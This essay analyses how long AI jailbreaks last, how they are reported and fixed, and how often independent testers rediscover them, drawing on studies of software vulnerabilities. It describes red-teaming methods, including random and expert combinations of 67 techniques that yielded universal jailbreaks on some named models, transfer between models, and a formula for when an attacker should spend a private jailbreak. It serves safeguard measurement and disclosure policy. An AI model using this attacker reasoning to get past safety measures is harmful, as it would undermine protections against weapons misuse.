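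These results seem far more favourable to attackers than Mitra's, but Chang and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, whereas Mitra also required the answer to be harmful. If Mitra had counted every non-refusal, between 14% and 52% of attacks would have carried over to another generation. The Gemma generations also differ in size and design, while Chang and colleagues kept both constant. Their models had at most a billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for commercial systems, and none of the models received a fix aimed at a particular jailbreak.

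### From a report to a fix

Before a developer can make a targeted fix, somebody has to find the jailbreak and report it. The developer then reproduces it, judges whether it matters, changes a classifier or the model's training, and tests the change. In software, outsiders can measure how long much of this process takes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, used 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and gives them 120 days to act. Among the flaws the makers fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

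No comparable data series exists for jailbreaks. In one case, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier against the reported technique. Under three weeks is quick by software standards, but Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its main product was offline. Davies mentioned that UK AISI had also found and reported several attacks and helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix them, but did not say how long the fixes took.

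Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Acceptance rates were 90% for reports of attacks that copy a model, 71% for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads), and 27% for jailbreaks. These rates cannot be shares of all 264 companies, since fewer than a fifth mentioned AI flaws. The sample also includes many firms that build products on other companies' models. Among companies that supply models themselves, only 8% had no reporting channel, though about half did not mention AI flaws.

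The largest developers have reporting channels, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found most of them unsuitable for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could help attackers and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they object to secrecy that continues after a jailbreak has been fixed.

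Under such confidentiality terms, a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be fixed by the company that received the report but keep working on the others' models, because the finder may not be free to warn them. The terms also hide the date of the fix, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the jailbreak lasted. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Finders may tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic.

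Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for ordinary security flaws. Google said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directed users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair supports their claim, but only for a single technique. Google's argument is stronger if it means that a classifier leaves the model's underlying weakness in place, but even then the company would need to know which attacks work. Feedback buttons are a poor way to learn this because they collect single answers and leave no room to describe the method.

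SpaceXAI excluded problems with its model from its bounty programme and gave an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it made the model give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help to prove negligence. That would explain the lack of a personal reply, but so would having too few staff to handle reports. Both have an interest in the matter, as Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

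In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI considered how to adapt software practice to AI safeguards. They proposed two kinds of scheme, which Professional Security lists as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work. Their open questions included how to fix reported weaknesses and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

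Giving jailbreaks identifiers would help to date them as well as to organise repairs. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. It can notify every affected company but cannot make them respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house that would also publish how long flaws in each model take to fix, information outsiders now lack.

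### Hosted models and open weights

A company that hosts its own model does not have to wait for users to install a patch, so if it reacts quickly, a jailbreak can stop working very soon after it becomes public. The company still has to fix each model it offers, because a fix to the newest model does not protect users of older ones. If a model is never fixed, the jailbreak works until the company retires that model.

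Nobody can recall open weights, and releasing a better model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Google released Gemma 1 in 2024, and Mitra could still run it in 2026 and break it with 21.3% of the attacks built for it. Attackers can also choose the most vulnerable generation, which in Mitra's tests was Gemma 3, released after the more resistant Gemma 2. They may not need a jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals. Davies reported much less progress in protecting such models. A jailbreak for an open model stays useful until the model is too weak or outdated to be worth attacking.

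### The jailbreaks that nobody reports

Publicly known jailbreaks of leading hosted models may stop working quickly, judging by 0DIN's counts and Franco's fixed templates. RAND measured how long privately held software vulnerabilities last, but nobody has done the same for privately held jailbreaks. Publicly known jailbreaks are a poor substitute for private ones because developers can collect them, test against them and train classifiers on them. Developers can't target a fix at an unreported jailbreak until they notice it or somebody else reports it.

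An attacker may have good reason to keep one in reserve. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on this choice, describes a simple model. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that the chance it still works after t months is 2^(−t/h). Suppose also that misuse becomes more valuable as AI improves, gaining one unit of value every τ months, the time in which the capability of models doubles. The expected value of waiting t months is then

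U(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ),

and it is highest at t = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that number is negative. With a constant hazard, h/ln 2 is the mean lifetime, so the attacker should wait for the mean lifetime minus the doubling time. The essay takes 4.3 months for the doubling time, from the evaluation group METR. Waiting then pays if the half-life exceeds about three months, and a half-life of a year implies a wait of 13 months.

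The answer depends almost entirely on h, for which the essay has no measured value. It cites RAND's median of about five years for software, which would imply a wait of nearly seven years. That seems much too long for an attack that must survive every new model released in that time. The formula also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once, though a careful attacker might use one for months. Using a jailbreak is probably riskier than using a software exploit, because the developer of a hosted model receives every prompt.

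RAND's lifetimes also leave out flaws that disappeared when a software maker rewrote the code. A new model is the equivalent of a rewrite for jailbreaks, and developers release new models several times a year. A private jailbreak could therefore stop working within months, even if it remained secret for a decade. An estimate for jailbreaks would need to report both how long they stay secret and how long they work, using a private group's dated records and regular retests of every stored attack.

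Even if jailbreaks last only a short time on average, an attacker who holds many could pose a lasting threat. Suppose an attacker has 20 private jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of surviving two model releases, the upper limit from 0DIN's counts. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one still works after both releases is 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83%. If all 20 exploit a weakness that a single update can remove, the chance could be far lower, down to 8.5% if they all survive or fail together.

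## How often a second person finds the same flaw

Before release, a developer fixes the jailbreaks its testers find, and attackers then search for those that remain. How much the testing helps depends on how often testers and attackers find the same jailbreaks. Suppose attackers would find ten jailbreaks in an untested model. If testers find eight of those ten and the developer fixes them, attackers are left with two. If testers find dozens of jailbreaks but only one of the attackers' ten, attackers are left with nine.

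Even a large overlap between the jailbreaks testers find and those attackers find may not be enough, since an attacker needs only one. If a model has ten jailbreaks and testers find each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, they find all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that a second, independent finder also finds within a stated period. Researchers became interested in it through a debate about whether looking for software flaws improves security. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that two people rarely find the same vulnerability, so fixing reported flaws mostly removes ones that attackers would never have found. He also argued that attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch before many users have installed it. Slow patching matters less for a model that its developer hosts, but if testers and attackers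 rarely find the same jailbreaks, testing a model before release does little to stop attackers.

### Counting duplicate reports

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption on Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit the people who report each flaw. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited somebody between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Since people named together may have worked together, Ozment checked whether they had found the flaw independently by reading their public reports or emailing them.

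The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder and people have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out. Patches usually took less than three months, but eight of the 14 rediscovered flaws stayed unpatched for more than 90 days, and one for 758 days. A longer wait gives a second finder more time, though 14 cases are too few to show that the delays led to the rediscoveries.

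Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a product that matters most for security, and all look for a new type of flaw once somebody announces it. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. Jailbreakers also share techniques, and many people now search for flaws with the same few AI models.

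*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a much larger source, the databases in which software projects log reported flaws. Staff mark a report as a duplicate when somebody has already reported the same flaw. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate from a different finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

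These figures come from an October 2017 revision. In July, Herr and colleagues had reported that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities had at least two independent finders within a year. They then learned that many of the Chrome duplicates were flaws that ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, had logged more than once, and that others were flaws one person had reported twice. They checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, kept only pairs from two different parties, and limited the sample to the browser version most people use. They still counted flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, because attackers can run similar tools.

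The revision lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. The team also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues from the same year, gives a third figure for Chrome, 6.2%. Its sample was almost as large as October's (1,739 flaws against 1,798) but contained 108 flaws with duplicates instead of 195. A rediscovery rate therefore means little without its rule for counting duplicates, since one team got such different rates for one browser in one year.

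Poor records can also hide rediscoveries. In 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so one of the best-known cases of rediscovery is missing from the data.

### Easy flaws go first

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected 25,358 reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox, of all severities. They separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary users run, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mostly testers run.

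| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Mean days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often as flaws in development releases. But stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and flaws in them stayed open about 6.5 times as long. Rediscovery only doubled despite this much greater opportunity, which suggests that the flaws in stable releases were harder to find. A rediscovery rate therefore depends on how many people searched and for how long, as well as how hard the flaws were to find.

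Most recorded rediscoveries came soon after the first report. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of those for Chrome and Android came within a month. Patches explain part of this, because they end the period in which anyone would report a duplicate. But Atefi and colleagues found the same decline among flaws that were still unpatched. Their fitted curve for Chromium puts the chance of rediscovery at roughly 1% on the first day after a report, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. They concluded that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. Some of the clustering may also arise because people tend to find flaws soon after programmers introduce them, which the team did not test.

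The evidence is mixed on whether serious flaws are easier or harder to rediscover. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. Atefi and colleagues, however, found that critical flaws in both browsers had higher rediscovery rates than most others. Larger rewards may have drawn more people to look for them.

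Bounty hunters may find the same flaws as criminals more or less often than they find the same flaws as each other. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. The exploited Firefox flaws were most often in a component called XPConnect, which appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports. The exploited flaws also tended to be more severe. The numbers are small, but these differences are a reason not to use duplicate reports among well-meaning testers to estimate how often testers and attackers find the same flaws.

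### Why RAND's rate looks so low

Ablon and Bogart reported that outsiders find and disclose only about 5.7% of a secret stock of vulnerabilities in a year. Clary noted that, if government stockpiles resemble BUSBY's, such figures suggest that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit. But if the hazard is constant, RAND's own mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies a hazard of 0.145 a year. Each flaw would then have a 13.5% chance of becoming public within a year (1 − e^(−0.145)), more than twice 5.7%.

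Both figures come from BUSBY's flaws, so the difference must come from how they were calculated. For the lower one, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that reviews its stock once a year and discards any flaws that have become public. They took the median share discarded per year, which was 5.76%. A median gives little weight to a few years with large losses. If an organisation lost 2%, 4%, 6%, 15% and 23% of its stock over five years, the median would be 6% but the mean would be 10%. BUSBY's yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

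The median understates the loss more as the periods get shorter. With reviews every 90 days, the median loss was 0.87%, which would compound to only 3.4% a year. With reviews every 30 days, it was zero because nothing became public in most periods, although about 40% of the stock became public over the 14 years. The claim that under 1% of flaws become public within 90 days therefore describes a typical quarter and is a poor guide to the average risk.

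The two calculations also used different sets of flaws. The yearly rate covers 192 flaws, including some that the software's maker had removed by rewriting the code and others whose status the analysts could not determine. Both kinds stayed in the total but could not count as found by others. The lifetime estimate covers 127 flaws, all known to be either secret or public. If the 192 flaws had been observed for as long on average as the 127, the same 63 deaths would give a hazard of about 9.6% a year instead of 14.5%. This difference and the use of a median could plausibly account for the whole gap.

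For a flaw that is still secret and still in the code, 13.5% is the better estimate. New flaws may be at greater risk, since about 21% of BUSBY's became public in their first year. That first-year figure is close to the Android rate reported by Herr and colleagues, who objected that RAND's 5.7% was too low.

The studies still measure different events, as the table shows.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as a second find | Share |
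|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | Another independent report, usually before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 192 private zero-days | An outsider makes the flaw public | 5.76% in the median year |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four products | A duplicate report from a different party | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Reported flaws in two browsers | A duplicate report from a different party | 4.3% to 12.4% |

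BUSBY chose flaws it could turn into working exploits, and these may be harder to find than the average reported bug. RAND could also follow a flaw for years, while the counts of duplicate reports mostly stop once the flaw is patched. All four studies miss rediscoveries that are kept secret, the problem Clary raised about RAND's study, so their rates are probably too low.

### Estimating what nobody has found

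Overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check how many of the marked fish are in a second catch. If there are few, the lake probably holds many more fish than they have caught.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a product, team B finds 30 without knowing A's results, and 6 flaws are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 40, or 15%. If B found 15% of all the flaws in the product, then its 30 flaws are 15% of the total, which must be 200. In general,

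N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number they both found. The teams have found 64 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 6), which leaves about 136 that neither has found.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only six shared flaws. Chance could easily have produced four, which would raise the estimate to 300, or nine, which would lower it to about 133. If the teams had found no flaws in common, the formula would give no estimate, and they would learn only that the total is probably large.

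A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier for everyone to find. The same two lists could come from a product with 620 flaws:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 20 | 600 | 620 |
| Found by team A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found by both | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Each team found half of the easy flaws, and these account for five of the six matches. B therefore seems to have found 15% of all the flaws, but it found only about 3% of the hard ones. The formula still gives 200, less than a third of the true number. It would give the right answer if applied to each column separately (10 × 10 / 5 = 20 and 30 × 20 / 1 = 600), but the teams would have to know which flaws were hard, and the estimate for the hard ones would depend on a single match. The browser data suggest that real products contain a mixture of easy and hard flaws.

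Other mistakes can make the estimate too high. If A examines only one part of the product and B another, they will find few of the same flaws, even if the product has few flaws in total. The estimate will also be too high if the teams fail to recognise matches. If they notice only three of the six shared flaws, it doubles to 400. If B has heard where A was looking, they will share too many flaws and the estimate will be too low.

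For a developer, it also matters whose flaws the overlap is measured against. If A is the developer's team and B an attacker, fixing A's 40 flaws removes 6 of the attacker's 30, or 20%, and leaves the attacker with 24. The attacker found only 15% of A's flaws, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the attacker's flaws A missed.

### When two jailbreaks are the same

Calculating the overlap between two sets of jailbreaks requires a rule for deciding which ones match. Suppose two testers each disguise a harmful request, using different ciphers. The rule would count two jailbreaks if it compared their wording but one if it compared their technique. It would also count one if it compared underlying causes and both attacks worked for the same reason, such as a classifier that performs poorly on encoded text. A rule based on which safeguard failed would count two if one attack got past the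 classifier and the other got past only the model's refusal training.

The rule for deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same can greatly change how often they match. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, the British and American government institutes and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers and the other nine used techniques such as role play. If sharing a broad technique makes two jailbreaks the same, at least 45% of pairs match, because that is the chance that two picked at random both use ciphers (19/28 × 18/27). No pairs match if the wording has to be identical.

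Software projects face a milder version of this problem. Herr and colleagues checked one Chrome flaw with two recorded duplicates and rejected both, because one concerned different software and staff could not reproduce the other. They also counted several flaws in Stagefright, an Android media library, as separate because the patch for one did not fix the others. Roughly speaking, two reports describe the same software flaw if one patch fixes both.

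A developer can apply this rule to jailbreaks without knowing why each one works. It would train a fix using only the first jailbreak and then test the second. If the second stops working, the two count as the same for the purpose of repair. The developer should then swap the two jailbreaks and repeat the test, because a fix for a broad attack may stop a narrow one even if a fix for the narrow one doesn't stop the broad one.

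Whether two jailbreaks count as the same flaw under this rule depends on the fix. A classifier that blocked every request would make all jailbreaks count as one, so the developer needs to report how many harmless requests the fix also blocks. The developer also needs to set a threshold for "stops working". The rule still suits the question of whether testers remove the flaws attackers would find, because it measures which other jailbreaks each fix stops. Treating jailbreaks as the same only when their wording matches makes the overlap look too small, and grouping them by broad technique probably makes it look too large.

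### Hundreds of jailbreaks from 67 techniques

The research behind Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks shows why a rule is needed. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a team led by FAR.AI started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team combined them in 1,000 random ways, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tried all 1,500 on four leading models in July 2026.

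The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each area. Those that did well enough were tested on 24 more, and finally on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more areas.

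| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers recognised. If it missed the same share for every combination, one that worked 90% of the time would score only about 69% and fail the test. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and UK AISI, with more access, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

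But 385 working combinations are not 385 separate weaknesses. They draw on the same 67 techniques, and many differ only in a few details. Timm and colleagues offer a way to allow for this. They measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique common to all. They then calculate an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. If all n jailbreaks are equally effective and the average similarity between pairs is r, their formula reduces to

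n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of jailbreaks in a list depends on their average similarity, r. Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common, about 1.8 if r is 0.5, and one if they are identical. The effective number can never exceed 1/r. If r were 0.2, the limit would be 5. A list of 63 jailbreaks would then count as 4.7, and a list of 385 as 4.9.

Timm and colleagues use this correction to estimate how much effort a search takes, because they think near-duplicates make a working jailbreak harder to find. This is doubtful for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, as theirs does. The expected number of tries before the first success depends on the share of combinations that work, not on how similar they are. Similarity matters more to a developer estimating how many repairs are needed, but it is only a guide, because the same repair may block two jailbreaks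 that share no technique.

The team also argued that the expert had exploited the same weak points as the random search, because both did well against the same models in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and area. This shows that both found the same safeguards weak, but they could have beaten them in different ways. A more direct test would be to fix the 63 jailbreaks of Grok that the random search found and count how many of the expert's 385 still worked. If nearly all stopped working, then fixing what random testing finds would remove most of what a skilled attacker with this toolkit could find. The result would be weaker evidence about attackers with other methods.

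### From one company's model to another's

A jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on another's, so people who search for flaws in a poorly protected model may unintentionally find attacks that work on a better protected one.

The counts from Timm and colleagues set a lower limit on this overlap. The expert chose 500 combinations without tailoring them to either model, and 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations must have worked on both models, just over half of those that worked on Gemini. If success on the two models were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 178. The overlap means slightly less than it seems to, because a combination could be universal for cyberattacks on one model and for chemical weapons on the other.

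None of these combinations was universal on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Jailbreaks that work on weakly protected models may therefore be little direct help against strongly protected ones, at least when the attacker doesn't adapt them. Jailbreaks also transferred inconsistently between subjects. On Grok 4.5, no combination was universal for biology, although hundreds were universal in at least one other subject.

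Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped only in some cases. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, so they rewrote each technique before testing it. An attacker could also rewrite a technique when moving from one company's model to another's.

Automated attacks offer another route. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes how an attacker can develop a universal jailbreak on an open model, whose internals are visible, and use the same text on a larger commercial one. It treats transfer as a major danger partly because no method then existed for producing universal jailbreaks of large frontier models without access to their internals. Timm and colleagues have since produced such jailbreaks with only ordinary access through the companies' programming interfaces. Mitra's tests on Gemma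 also showed that automated attacks do not always transfer well.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks. They want members to say publicly how much they use the arrangement.

### Overlap figures that developers could publish

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published duplicate rates for their jailbreak bounties, although both must decide whether a new report repeats an old one. They could publish the number of reports, the number of distinct jailbreaks and the share found by more than one person without revealing how to carry out an attack. To make the figures useful, they would also have to state how many people took part, what rule they used to match reports and how long each jailbreak stayed unfixed, since a high rate might only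 mean that repairs were slow. They would also need to remove repeat reports from the same person, because some software bounty hunters have used several names to submit the same flaw repeatedly.

A planned comparison before release would be more informative. The developer could give two teams the same version of a model, keep them from sharing results, and publish how many jailbreaks each found, how many both found, and how long they worked. Several pairs would be better than one, particularly if the teams used different methods, because two teams with the same tools will mostly find the same easy jailbreaks.

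Researchers who study bug reports have little data from after a flaw is patched. Model developers can collect such data by fixing the public model and keeping an unfixed copy for testing. New teams could attack that copy months later without leaving any user exposed. The share of known jailbreaks they rediscover would show how the overlap between teams' findings grows with time and effort.

To measure the overlap with real attackers, the developer could collect attack attempts from real traffic, including those that failed, and replay them on both the fixed model and an unfixed copy. If 50 attempts succeeded on the unfixed copy and 20 of them also succeeded on the fixed model, the fixes would have stopped 60% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attackers who change their approach after being blocked would make this figure hard to interpret, so the developer should use each attacker's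 earliest attempts. Counting how many of the jailbreaks that turn up after release the testers had already found would give a number close to zero even if the testing had worked perfectly, because the fixes stop attackers from using those jailbreaks.

Companies could also report what share of the jailbreaks submitted to them work on other companies' models. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could test all reported jailbreaks on every major model and publish how often they transfer, which no single company is well placed to measure.

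## Whether finding and fixing flaws uses them up

Capture-recapture gives a rough count of the flaws in a product at one moment. Developers also need to know whether depletion occurs, meaning that the count falls as they fix reported flaws. If it does, an AI company that keeps paying testers and repairing what they find should end up with a model that is hard to break. Otherwise, the next attacker has about as many jailbreaks to find as the last one had.

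### Sparse or dense

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 essay on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier considered whether the US government should report the software flaws its agencies find or keep them secret for use in attacks. He thought the answer depended on how many flaws there are. If flaws are sparse, every repair improves security and may also stop a rival who knows of the same flaw from using it. If they are plentiful, different searchers mostly find different flaws, so a repair barely slows the next attacker.

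In *The Undiscovered* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer wrote that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He had earlier proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market, which makes sense only if vulnerabilities are scarce. A contributor to Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* doubted that they are scarce, and also doubted that Russian and Chinese owners would sell.

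Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, since some are much easier to find than others. Tools that remove a whole class of easy flaws can therefore help a great deal, even if many hard ones remain. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) adds that flaws may be sparse in a heavily studied program such as Chrome or OpenSSL, but programmers keep writing new code that contains new flaws. On this view, fixing flaws can make one program secure without making software as a whole safer.

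In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argued from the theory of computation that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as freedom from vulnerabilities. Spring therefore recommended spending on fast patching and on systems that can withstand a break-in. But the theorem only rules out a method that works on all programs. It doesn't prove that any particular program has endless flaws, or that attackers could find them with the time and money they have.

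### What depletion would look like

Engineers use reliability-growth models to predict how quickly faults will appear as a product matures. The simplest version starts with N flaws and assumes that searchers find each one at the same rate r, that every fix works, and that nobody adds new flaws. After time t, a share e^(−rt) of the flaws remains, so the number of discoveries per unit of time is

N·r·e^(−rt).

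Suppose one product has 100 flaws and r is 0.2 a year. Discoveries start at 20 a year and fall to about 7 a year after five years. Another product has 10,000 flaws, each much harder to find, and r is 0.002 a year. Discoveries also start at 20 a year, but are still at 19.8 after five years. A flat curve therefore suggests that nearly all the flaws are still there. It also suggests that two searchers will rarely find the same flaw, because half of the second product's flaws would still be undiscovered after about 350 years.

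The rate at which people find flaws may not show how many remain. More searchers or newly added code can keep discoveries level even when a product has few flaws left, and discoveries can fall in a product full of flaws because people have lost interest.

### Rescorla's test

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for a decline in the discovery of flaws over time, using the US government's vulnerability database. The test covered one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with between 39 and 111 flaws per release. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant fall in discoveries for any of them. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

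Discoveries did fall with age when Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws. The fitted curve started at 31.3 discoveries a month and decayed with a time constant of 48.6 months, which implies about 1,521 flaws in total (31.3 × 48.6) and a half-life of 2.8 years. (The paper gives the half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) Even this decline overstates depletion, because many of the programs were too new to have any old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, a weaker claim than that the rate was constant.

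Rescorla also asked whether a person who finds a flaw should disclose it. Let C_pub be the harm that attackers do after disclosure, mostly to people who have not yet installed the patch, and C_priv the harm that secret attackers do before it. Disclosure brings C_pub for certain. Silence brings both kinds of harm, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability p. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

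p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 10%, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought they were more likely to do less harm, since few attackers know of the flaw before it is disclosed. Even if an attacker were certain to find the flaw eventually, disclosure would make the harm happen sooner. With the pooled lifetimes and a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% worse than disclosure for disclosure to be worthwhile.

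This argument is much weaker for a hosted AI model, because users have no patch to install and the company can fix a jailbreak without publishing it. Rescorla acknowledged that quiet fixes change the calculation. C_pub is then close to zero, so a fix can be worth making even if attackers would probably never have found that jailbreak, provided the fix doesn't block too many harmless requests.

### Twenty-eight reports after fifty-eight

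Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They searched the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, to find when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in version 2.3, where the study began. New code could not add flaws to that group, so it could not hide a decline in reports of them.

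Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In Ozment and Schechter's fitted model, the expected rate fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42. The decline became statistically significant on a standard trend test only after six years of data. In 2005, with four and a half years of data on an earlier version, Ozment could not rule out a constant rate, so a real decline may also have gone undetected in Rescorla's shorter records.

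Half of the 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. The 2.6-year figure is a minimum because the study could not include flaws that nobody had yet found. An exponential curve did not fit the data, so Ozment and Schechter declined to give a half-life in the strict sense.

A different growth model did fit, and by its estimate people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Geer describes a simpler way to make such an estimate, which biologists use when they hunt twice with equal effort and keep what they catch. If the catches are n₁ and n₂, the original stock was about

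n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

For OpenBSD this gives 58²/30, or 112 flaws, of which 26 would remain. But catches of 50 and 36, both within the study's margins of error, would give 179 flaws, of which 93 would remain. *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) later found that some discoveries had led to others, which breaks an assumption of these models. Ozment declined to fit one, but still found evidence that the discovery rate was falling. The decline is therefore fairly well established, unlike the estimates of how many flaws remained, although people may have been searching less, and nobody measured how much they searched.

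New code introduced flaws that replaced many of those the developers removed. The totals below are sums of Ozment and Schechter's counts of the flaws removed during each release period.

| When the flaw entered the code | Ended in versions 2.3 to 2.9 | Ended in versions 3.0 to 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| By version 2.3 | 55 | 32 |
| Later | 18 | 35 |
| All | 73 | 67 |

The first column covers seven releases and the second covers eight. Per release, the total number of flaws fell from about 10 to about 8, while the number of old flaws halved. Someone who looked only at the totals could easily have missed the depletion.

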